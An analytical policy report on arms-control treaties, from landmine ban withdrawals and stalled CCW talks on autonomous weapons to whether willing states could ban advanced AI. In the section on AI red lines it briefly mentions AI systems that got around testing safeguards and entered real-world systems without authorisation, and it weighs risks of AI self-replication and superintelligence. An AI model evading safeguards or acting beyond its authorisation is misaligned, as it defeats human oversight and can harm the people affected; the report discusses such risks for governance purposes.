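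Defenders of the treaties answer that the damage has stayed in one region. The mine ban still has 162 members, and at their December 2025 meeting they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak, according to the Arms Control Association. Others were more understanding, including Canada, which regretted the exits but blamed them on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its threats to other neighbours.

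The mine ban treaty has also gained the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon as new members. The first two are remote from any war, but Lebanon has fought repeatedly with Israel, which is outside the treaty. Lebanon is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only safe countries accept the ban, although its army could not have expected mines to stop Israel.

Campaigners consider the exits harmful. MAG calls the five withdrawals an unprecedented setback, and Humanity & Inclusion (2026) says Lithuania's departure from the cluster munition ban further eroded the norm.

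The mine ban failed to keep most of the members that feared a Russian invasion, as the sceptics say. But the way they left is evidence against the claim that it never restrained anyone. The five gave formal notice instead of secretly building stocks, and Finland will have no newly made mines until about three years after its government decided it needed them. Kasčiūnas' complaint about the cluster munition ban likewise listed things that Lithuania wanted to do and could not.

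The timing of the exits is less helpful for judging the norm's strength. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and its neighbours waited three years before moving to leave the mine ban. The norm may have held them back for that long, or they may have changed their minds after 2023, when Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive.

Later events could help settle the dispute, but some would fit both views. If the five rejoin after Russia stops being a threat, sceptics will say that these countries no longer need mines. Rejoining while Russia still looked dangerous would be much stronger evidence for the norm. Mine use during an invasion would show little beyond what these governments have already announced. If one of them laid mines in peacetime or exported them, it would suggest that the old restraint had disappeared.

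Further exits would be most informative if they happened far from Russia. If a member in Asia or Africa left when a neighbour became more threatening, the problem would clearly be general. Within Europe, Norway is the best test because it borders Russia, belongs to both bans and helped to create them. Its departure would suggest that even a founder's commitment depends on feeling safe.

### Making a treaty harder to leave

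Leaving the mine ban was formally easy. Each government had to write an explanation, wait six months and put up with criticism. Finland faces a longer delay in returning to mines because it destroyed its stocks, as the treaty required, and now has to set up production. For a country in that position, the duty to destroy weapons slows a return to them more than the notice period does.

A longer notice period would give other members more time to offer help or reassurance. However, a government that expected an attack within a year might break the treaty rather than wait two years to leave it. Others might refuse to join.

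The treaties also require members to give up a weapon whatever their neighbours do. By contrast, the Hague declarations of 1899 applied only in wars between their members and stopped applying if an outsider joined the fighting. A similar clause might have kept Finland in the mine ban, since it could then have used mines against Russia, a non-member. But Finland would have needed to keep a stock of mines ready, and a treaty that let every member that felt threatened do the same could not have led to the destruction of as many mines as the mine ban did.

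Leaving a treaty can make a neighbour more hostile, even one that was never bound by it. *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин на 100 млн евро* (Belkin, 2026), a Russian state media report, says that Russia's ambassador in Helsinki said Russia would take security measures in response to Finland's militarisation and its exit from the mine ban. The threat was vague, and Russia was already using mines on a large scale.

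Withdrawals also create difficulties for allies that stay in the treaty. Canada leads NATO's multinational force in Latvia, so Canadian troops, who are barred from laying mines, could be defending the country beside Latvian troops who are allowed to use them. When Canada ratified the treaty, it attached a declaration on joint operations that was written for this kind of situation, but with the United States in mind.

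### How fast an AI limit could unravel

Members could abandon a treaty limiting advanced AI much faster than the mine ban, because they would have less to rebuild. A government that stopped its companies from training a more capable model would still have the chips, the engineers and the code, and training could restart within days. An army could turn an ordinary drone back into an autonomous weapon with a software update. Six months' notice would then be almost the only delay, and a state could use that time to prepare.

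An AI treaty would have to cover hardware to create the kind of delay that Finland faces. Members might dismantle some data centres, or place chips under joint control so that nobody could restart training without the others knowing. Countries with few advanced chips could easily accept this, but their withdrawal would also matter least.

Fear would probably also spread further under an AI agreement than under the mine ban. Finnish mines do not endanger Portugal or Brazil, so Finland's exit gave those countries no military reason to follow. A secret lead in advanced AI might threaten every other member at once. The first departure would make the rest less safe, and each further one would add to the pressure to leave. Members might also act on a false alarm, because a rival's progress in AI could be hidden or exaggerated, whereas everyone could see Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

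If an AI treaty copied the wartime rule and barred members from leaving during a crisis, a government that expected a crisis would have good reason to leave beforehand. Inspections that continued through the notice period would reduce the advantage of a sudden exit. Members could also agree in advance that they would all be released together if an outsider trained a system above a stated level, so they wouldn't have to guess when others might leave. But the least cautious outsider would then determine how long the treaty lasted, and with the United States and China both outside, members might be released before it took effect.

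## Autonomous weapons as the first AI test, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons are the first use of AI that campaigners have tried to limit with the method used against landmines. Most governments now say they want a treaty on these weapons, but in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) again failed to open negotiations.

### What Stop Killer Robots asks for

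The NGOs that launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has since moved to a two-part approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, describes a treaty that would:

- ban autonomous weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control;
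- ban autonomous weapons that target people;
- require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that a person understands what the weapon will do, decides to use it in particular circumstances and can intervene. A treaty requiring such control would bar an army from installing a gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line, but would let a navy keep a ship's automatic defence against missiles if the crew limited where and when it operated. Many armed forces already have such defences and would be unlikely to accept a total ban.

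By July 2022 most CCW members supported some version of the two parts, but they disagreed about which weapons to ban. In a paper, seven European states proposed banning only weapons that lack human control altogether, which could leave some weapons that target people legal.

### From expert meetings to agreed elements

CCW members decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) then took over. In 2019 members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which added no new prohibitions. The principles affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for their use, and that states should review new weapons for legality.

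The December 2021 review conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). Three months later, Russia held up a five-day session for two days by refusing to adopt the agenda. It complained that its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over Ukraine. Human Rights Watch recounts that in July 2022 Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on a draft report, but the United States and many other countries defended the NGOs.

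In 2023 members gave the group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations (2025)). Both sides could accept the phrase because an instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary text. The mandate was the group's first to last three years, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The CCW as a whole was less active. Its 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

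Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, whose disarmament committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on states' views | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal talks in New York | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
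| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements, with a view to negotiations | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move the CCW on to negotiations | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the first resolution and against the last two. The 2026 text asked the CCW to negotiate "an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The text did not specify that the instrument be binding, so the vote overstates support for a treaty.

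The expert group agreed on its elements on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them to a preparatory meeting that month, according to an automated transcript (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply, and require human judgment and control. They also list accountability measures and ways to reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime. Austria told the same meeting that the result was well below its expectations, because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared.

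Even the definition required choices about what to exclude. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Read literally, this excludes a drone that completes an attack by itself after a person has picked the target, a design that can help it cope with a jammed radio link.

### The review conference of November 2026

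The conference had two main proposals before it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol in 25 days of talks during 2027 and have a draft ready that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). All except Panama had belonged to the core group of at least one earlier ban. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of those talks.

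Russia stalled the opening day, 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

At mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its 128 members, which would have been enough under the two-thirds rule of the Oslo and Dublin conferences. Support for negotiating from the experts' text was narrower, at least beforehand. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 CCW members ready to do so.

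Diplomats did most of the drafting behind closed doors. The most detailed account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an article in Spoiler Alert. Lex International, which publishes that newsletter, favours a treaty, and its founder is Beatrice Fihn, the former director of ICAN. The account gives this sequence:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
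|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled many delegates |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
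| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Other reports confirm the outcome but not every step. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) says that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) says that The Guardian reported the same wording and an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections.

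The reports differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, names only Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Løvold also blames both in the headline, but says that Russia alone made the last objections, which were to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The American role is clearer from earlier in the week, when the United States asked for five years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

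The new mandate is a small advance on 2021. The experts must now elaborate "an instrument" instead of "possible measures", and they have a target date. But the instrument may have no legal force, and any member can still block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

### What Russia and the United States say

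Russia said at the September meeting that the laws of war already cover weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. In its view, these weapons can reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control is important but said each state should decide how to exercise it. Russia also said that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion, and that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

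American delegates have made some of the same arguments but put more weight on voluntary rules. In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. In December 2021 an American delegate, Josh Dorosin, told the expert group that a non-binding code of conduct was the best way forward. The next year the United States led six countries in proposing "principles and best practices". Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the United States objects to an international obligation more than to human control itself.

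The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons has some merit. A precise weapon that holds its fire when uncertain could kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier. Russia said in 2022 that such weapons cannot panic, and Cuba's delegate replied that the human tendency to panic might be a good thing. But if autonomous weapons can be made safer for civilians, that is a reason to set standards for them, as the second part of the two-part approach would. Austria objected that if control were left to each state, governments would interpret the law in many different ways.

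### Why the landmine script has not worked so far

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with earlier ones and argued that it followed the landmine campaign too closely. Autonomy is harder to define than a landmine because it is a function that software can add to many kinds of weapon. It also had few documented victims when they wrote, whereas a mine could be photographed beside its victim. They advised campaigners to demand a duty of human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also suggested relying less on the claim that machines will hit the wrong people and more on the ethical objection to letting machines kill.

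The campaign has since moved in that direction with the two-part approach, which is built around human control. Defining the weapons also no longer looks like the main obstacle. Russia and the United States accepted a description of them in September 2026, and the talks failed two months later over whether to negotiate at all.

The shortage of documented victims is still a problem for campaigners. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but adds that humans still control such weapons for now. Campaigners would have to prove that a machine rather than its operator chose the victim, which may not be possible from the wreckage.

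Military demand is a simpler explanation. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a January 2026 Pentagon memo that ordered officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI, including for "kill chain execution". The following month, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused to license its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. China's army has also sought AI that can find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

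This demand explains why the leading powers resist a treaty, but not why almost a hundred other governments have waited for them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an NGO that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. Powerful states therefore have their own reason to want controls, although a treaty would not bind such groups directly.

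Human Rights Watch blames the forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because it lacks the shared goal, voting, deadlines and openness to NGOs that helped the earlier bans. Events at the November conference largely supported this explanation. But supporters of a treaty could have moved negotiations outside the CCW at any time, as the landmine and cluster munition coalitions did.

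Kamnerdrat suggests why they have not. In 1997 public pressure helped bring France and the United Kingdom over to the landmine ban despite American opposition, but no permanent member of the Security Council or major developer of autonomous weapons has broken with the CCW. Consistent with this, Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject in September 2026.

Kamnerdrat also points to divisions within the campaign. Academics and roboticists wanted to argue that autonomous weapons could start arms races and make the world less stable. Larger advocacy groups pressed them to focus on civilians and the laws of war, which alienated some of the experts. This may have weakened the campaign in its early years, but it explains little about 2026. Human Rights Watch's 2022 report also warns of an arms race and of weapons spreading to armed groups, and the campaign has since won over most of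 the CCW's members.

Demand for these weapons and the consensus rule together explain the deadlock in Geneva well. The lack of a breakaway process is probably due more to its potential leaders, who still want the military powers to take part.

### Leaving the CCW or waiting until 2028

States that want a binding treaty can organise their own conference, ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, or continue talks in the CCW for two more years. They could also combine these options.

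| Route | How states would decide | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent conference | By a two-thirds vote, if it copied Oslo and Dublin | The organisers can set the goal, the deadline and the access for NGOs | It needs a host, and the military powers may stay away |
| General Assembly mandate | By vote, as in the nuclear ban talks | Every UN member can take part, and no single host has to bear the pressure | Opponents can attend without accepting the goal |
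| CCW until 2028 | By consensus | Russia, China and the United States take part | Any one of them can block the result |

In 2022, Human Rights Watch argued for negotiating outside the CCW. It calculated that the three earlier bans took between 7 and 15 months from the start of the process to adoption. To address the concern that producers would stay away, it noted that more than half of the countries with cluster munitions and two thirds of the producers and users took part in the Oslo process. It also argued that work could continue in the CCW alongside an outside process. The 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which implies that there can be others.

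The report favored either kind of outside process over the CCW, but noted a drawback to the General Assembly route. During the nuclear talks, diplomats shut NGOs and the Red Cross out of the closed meetings that settled the final text. A conference on autonomous weapons would need outside experts even more, because many small countries have few specialists in military AI.

One argument for staying in the CCW is that Russia, China and the United States agreed to the September elements, however thin, and a breakaway process might lead those governments to disown them. In den Bosch argued that the CCW lets states with different technology and security concerns deal with one another directly. Britain added that the work needs legal, military and technical expertise. States writing a treaty without the main developers could misjudge what the weapons do, and the treaty would not bind the armies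 most likely to use them first. Two years is also a short wait compared with the thirteen that states have already spent.

The weakness in this argument is that Russia opposes new restrictions in principle. Two more years of drafting are unlikely to change its position, and it will still have a veto in 2028. A new American president might take a different view, but would not take office until January 2029. Pakistan told the conference that the CCW's credibility depended on whether the conference agreed to negotiations, and even some governments that prefer the CCW may now find it hard to defend.

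The record therefore favours negotiating outside the CCW for governments that want a binding text. But the 163 votes in New York were for negotiations inside the CCW, and some of those governments would not support talks elsewhere. For comparison, 113 states voted to open the nuclear ban talks. Neither Associated Press nor NPR reported that any government had offered in November 2026 to host separate talks, as Canada and Norway did for the earlier bans. Without a host, the General Assembly is the more likely route, and its disarmament committee next meets in regular session in autumn 2027.

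A combined approach would continue the Geneva talks while a core group drafted a stronger text elsewhere, starting from the September elements. The group could then use what the military powers have already accepted without giving them a veto over the rest. But small delegations would have to staff two sets of talks, and opponents could argue that others should stay out of the second because the CCW is still working on the issue.

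### Declarations that bind nobody

Some governments have sought agreement on military AI through political declarations, which have no legal force. The best known come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the documents of the first two summits. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, reports that only 35 endorsed the document of the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Hiebert counts 85 participating countries at that summit. China had endorsed the 2023 document and the United States had endorsed the 2024 one, but neither endorsed the third.

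These documents mostly set out practices that governments already claim to follow, such as using AI in line with the laws of war. Both leading AI powers did not endorse the A Coruña summit's text even though it was voluntary, which weakens the usual argument for such modest texts, that great powers will accept them. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the low support partly to strain between the United States and its allies, which has made governments wary of signing principles that Washington might oppose. If they are right, weakening a text would not necessarily bring the endorsements back.

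Horowitz and Kahn still want middle powers to continue the summits without worrying much about whether the United States and China take part. Armies are adopting AI quickly and need to learn from one another how to test and use it safely. Hiebert hopes that a code of conduct can survive until the military powers see its value. Human Rights Watch objected in 2022 that voluntary guidelines could legitimise autonomous weapons, because an army that followed them could present its weapons as responsible. That risk is greatest when governments offer a declaration in place of a treaty, as the United States did in Geneva. A declaration limited to testing and training would be harder to use that way, and it could give countries with little military AI some of the expertise they need to negotiate binding rules.

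## Whether a ban among willing states could limit advanced AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without opening treaty negotiations, although these weapons resemble mines more than any other use of AI does. Some campaigners still hope that willing states could agree on limits for advanced AI in general without waiting for the United States and China. For such a treaty to prevent a catastrophe, five premises would have to be true:

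1. Willing states can agree on a text.
2. The text can define what it bans.
3. There is a humanitarian case for the ban that moves the public.
4. The ban changes what governments and companies do outside its membership.
5. The change is large enough, and comes soon enough, to prevent the harm.

The landmine ban met the first three premises and, for a long time, much of the fourth. It depended far less on the fifth, because a mine ban that comes late or covers only some countries still saves people.

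### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have signed several international texts on AI, but none of those below bans a type of AI system.

| Text | Who supports it | Legal force | Main request or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, May 2024 | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Binding on members, but not in force by then | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI |
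| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | None | Governments should agree on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | None | Mandatory testing before release |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies at first | None | Share test results and warnings of serious incidents |
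| UN secretary-general's call, 23 November 2026 | António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados | None | A framework for managing AI risks within a year |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, so it would do little to restrain armies. Parties can apply its rules to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Javadi reports in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the United States and its non-European allies wanted this choice, and that the EU gave way because Washington might otherwise have left the talks. NGOs were kept off the drafting committee at Washington's request, whereas several governments had included them in their delegations to the 1997 landmine treaty talks in Oslo.

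The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. By the end of June 2026, the only one on record was the EU's, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed all three ratifications from members and one more from any eligible party.

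The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partner organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They suggested that 2026 could end with an Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or with a group of willing states starting treaty talks. Governments have since asked for less. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued in September 2026, asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Its signatories include Canada, Norway, Ireland and South Africa, which all helped lead earlier bans.

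The Paris Call has grown since its first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. The companies promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

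Guterres asked governments to begin discussing shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports a one-year deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue the proposal.

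Willing states could probably agree on a treaty about advanced AI, but it is much less certain that the treaty would forbid anyone to develop it. Governments may sign these texts because nobody has to stop doing anything, and a proposed ban might split the group. The landmine coalition also began with a vague text that set no deadline, and it had a treaty within a year, which shows that a coalition can harden its position quickly once a host sets a date. But many states in that coalition already wanted a ban, while the leaders who signed the September appeal asked for tests and standards.

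### Defining the banned system or use

The *Global Call* gives examples of red lines without endorsing any of them. Some restrict what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or pose as a human without disclosing that it is an AI. Others restrict what AI systems can do, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation.

Readers of CeSIA's announcement on the forum LessWrong soon found problems with the limits on what systems can do. One pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, an ordinary programming technique, already contain self-replicating entities. Another noted that AI companies use AI to write code and evaluate models, so a rule against self-improvement would have to set a permitted amount. If the rule only required human authorisation, an employee could approve whatever the AI proposed.

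Careful drafting could exclude ordinary software from a ban, much as the cluster munition ban uses five conditions to exclude certain weapons. Deciding how much self-improvement to permit is harder. The same reader suggested limiting how well AI agents perform long real-world tasks, such as running a small business. Inspectors could measure that only after a developer had trained the system, which is late for a ban on development. A limit on computing power would apply earlier, but governments would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to build more capable systems with the same chips.

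Shaw and colleagues argue that the threat from AI depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions it may influence. If so, a treaty can define a forbidden use more easily than a forbidden model, because it can specify which decisions people must make. Defining forbidden uses does not help with superintelligence, which people fear regardless of how it is used.

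### Moving the public

The organisers of the *Global Call* left the word "extinction" out of their text because, they said, it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. This helped them build a broad coalition, but the public will find a loss of control harder to picture than a child injured by a mine.

Supporters can reply that concern about AI is already widespread. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and AI developers that month about "unprecedented risks". Campaigners can also cite real incidents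 from the September appeal, which mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation.

But the countries that might form a majority for a treaty also want more AI. Landmine victims lived mostly in poorer countries, whose governments wanted the mines gone. At the Barbados summit, by contrast, participants urged support for keeping frontier models under human control but also asked for shared computing power and more investment in AI for the Global South. A campaign that asked these governments only to accept limits would probably struggle, but a treaty that limited dangerous systems while widening access to safer ones might satisfy both demands.

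### Reaching developers outside the treaty

American landmine policy stayed close to the ban for about three decades, until the war in Ukraine made restraint a disadvantage. Restraint on AI looks like a disadvantage to Washington from the start. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology instead, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

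Companies may accept limits that their government rejects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the United States did not. This gave the coalition a direct link to some developers, which the landmine treaty never had with mine producers. However, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the text sets no shared risk limits and that Google, Meta and China stayed out. CeSIA said the Call was weak. Companies can accept outside tests much more easily than they can agree to stop building their main product while competitors continue. Treaty members could add economic pressure through markets and the chip supply, but that is a different method from stigma.

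Another reply is that fear, rather than concern for reputation, could lead states to accept a ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it, so leaders who understood this would want a ban for their own survival. If the argument is right, a treaty would only have to help convince holdouts of the danger, without needing to shame them.

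This mechanism could work faster than stigma, since a leader can change policy after a single frightening briefing. But the leaders who most need convincing are in Washington and Beijing, and a treaty among other governments is an indirect way to reach them. Test results from their own experts would probably persuade them more.

### When one developer is enough

Each landmine does harm separately, so a ban can reduce the total harm even if some states refuse to join. If the members account for 40% of all mine use and stop, and nobody else lays more, the ban removes about 40% of the harm.

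A catastrophe that any one AI developer could cause is different. Suppose, as an illustration, that five developers each have a 5% chance of causing one, independently of the others. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the risk is about 23%. If one developer stops, the risk falls to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The table also shows the results under a much more pessimistic assumption.

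| Developers still building | Total risk if each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe | Total risk if each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 23% | 99.999% |
| Four | 19% | 99.99% |
| One | 5% | 90% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

If five developers each pose an independent 5% risk, the combined risk is about 23%. A partial ban that stopped one of them could still be valuable, since it would remove almost a fifth of that risk, which is similar to the landmine case. But if none of the five is based in a member state, the risk remains 23% unless the treaty influences outsiders. Most potential members have no such developer. The United Kingdom is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's American parent company could move the work.

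If each of five developers has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping four of them barely helps, because the fifth still poses a 90% risk. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a view close to this, which is why they want a ban that covers every country and that members would enforce with military force if necessary. People who think each developer poses less danger have more reason to value a treaty that leaves some developers out.

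The calculation leaves out how the risks are connected. If all five companies rely on the same flawed safety method, they might all fail together, and stopping one would reduce the risk by less than four points. The remaining developers might also hire the staff of the one that stopped and move faster, or they might slow down because they had one fewer rival, as a coalition would hope.

### Treaty timetables and AI forecasts

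Even a treaty that could eventually influence the leading developers might come too late. The table shows how long the earlier bans took, counting from the decision that started each process outside the consensus forums, and applies the same intervals to an AI treaty process that starts in January 2027.

| Treaty | Starting point | Months to adoption | Months to entry into force | An AI treaty at the same pace |
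|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | 11 | 29 | Adopted late 2027, in force mid-2029 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Norway's announcement, November 2006 | 18 | 44 | Adopted mid-2028, in force autumn 2030 |
| TPNW | General Assembly vote, December 2016 | 7 | 49 | Adopted mid-2027, in force early 2031 |

The Council of Europe's convention took 18 months to negotiate and was still waiting for ratifications two years after its adoption.

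The shortest recent forecasts leave less time than any of these. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when AI will be so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers. As of 10 November 2026, they all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They drew on the evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

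They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusion. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines than before. Even the forecaster who expected the milestone soonest then gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

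If the November forecast is right, an AI treaty negotiated as fast as any of the earlier ones would have a text around the time AI took over AI research, or later, and would take effect at least a year after that. If the August forecast is right, a treaty negotiated at the pace of the mine ban would enter into force a few months after the median date for that milestone. A process as slow as the Arms Trade Treaty's, which took eight years from the first UN vote to entry into force, would be in time only if the milestone came in 2035 or later.

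Supporters can shorten these intervals. Five countries declared that they would apply the mine ban early, before it took effect, and governments could do the same for AI or pass national laws first. A treaty that came soon after the milestone might still be useful, because the milestone is not itself a catastrophe. But faster ratification in countries without leading developers would not slow anyone down. The group's forecasts changed so much in three months that governments have reason to start on a treaty now and to seek quicker measures that don't depend on it.

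### Nuclear launch and superintelligence

The argument works much better for some limits than for others. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on developing superintelligence are near opposite ends of the range.

| Premise | AI control of nuclear launch | Developing superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| States can agree on a text | Likely, since even the United States and China have accepted the principle | Doubtful, since the governments' recent calls ask for tests and oversight |
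| The text can define the ban | Fairly clear for the decision itself, less so for AI that advises the person deciding | Difficult, because nobody knows which systems would lead to it |
| A humanitarian case moves the public | Strong, because survivors of nuclear attacks and tests can testify | Rests on a prediction that experts dispute |
| The ban changes conduct outside | Plausible, because nuclear powers would give up little | Unlikely while they expect large benefits from it |
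| The change is sufficient and in time | One violator could still cause a disaster, but others have little reason to copy it | One developer could be enough, and others' restraint may increase its reward |

A ban on AI control of missile launches fits the humanitarian disarmament model better than a ban on superintelligence, mainly because a government can comply alone without falling behind. If China kept people in charge of its missiles and Russia did not, China would lose little. But a country that stopped work on superintelligence while its rival continued might fear losing everything.

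Agreement in principle has still not become a treaty. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But Shaw and colleagues note that negotiators at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from the draft. A ban would also be hard to verify, because outsiders cannot inspect the software that controls another country's missiles. And an AI system could recommend a launch with too little time left for a human to make a real decision.

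Most of the states likely to join have no nuclear weapons, so their compliance would change nothing. The treaty would have to bring in nuclear powers, as the protocol on blinding lasers brought in the states that were developing those weapons. A coalition could draft the rule and keep asking the nuclear powers to accept it. At a UN meeting in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

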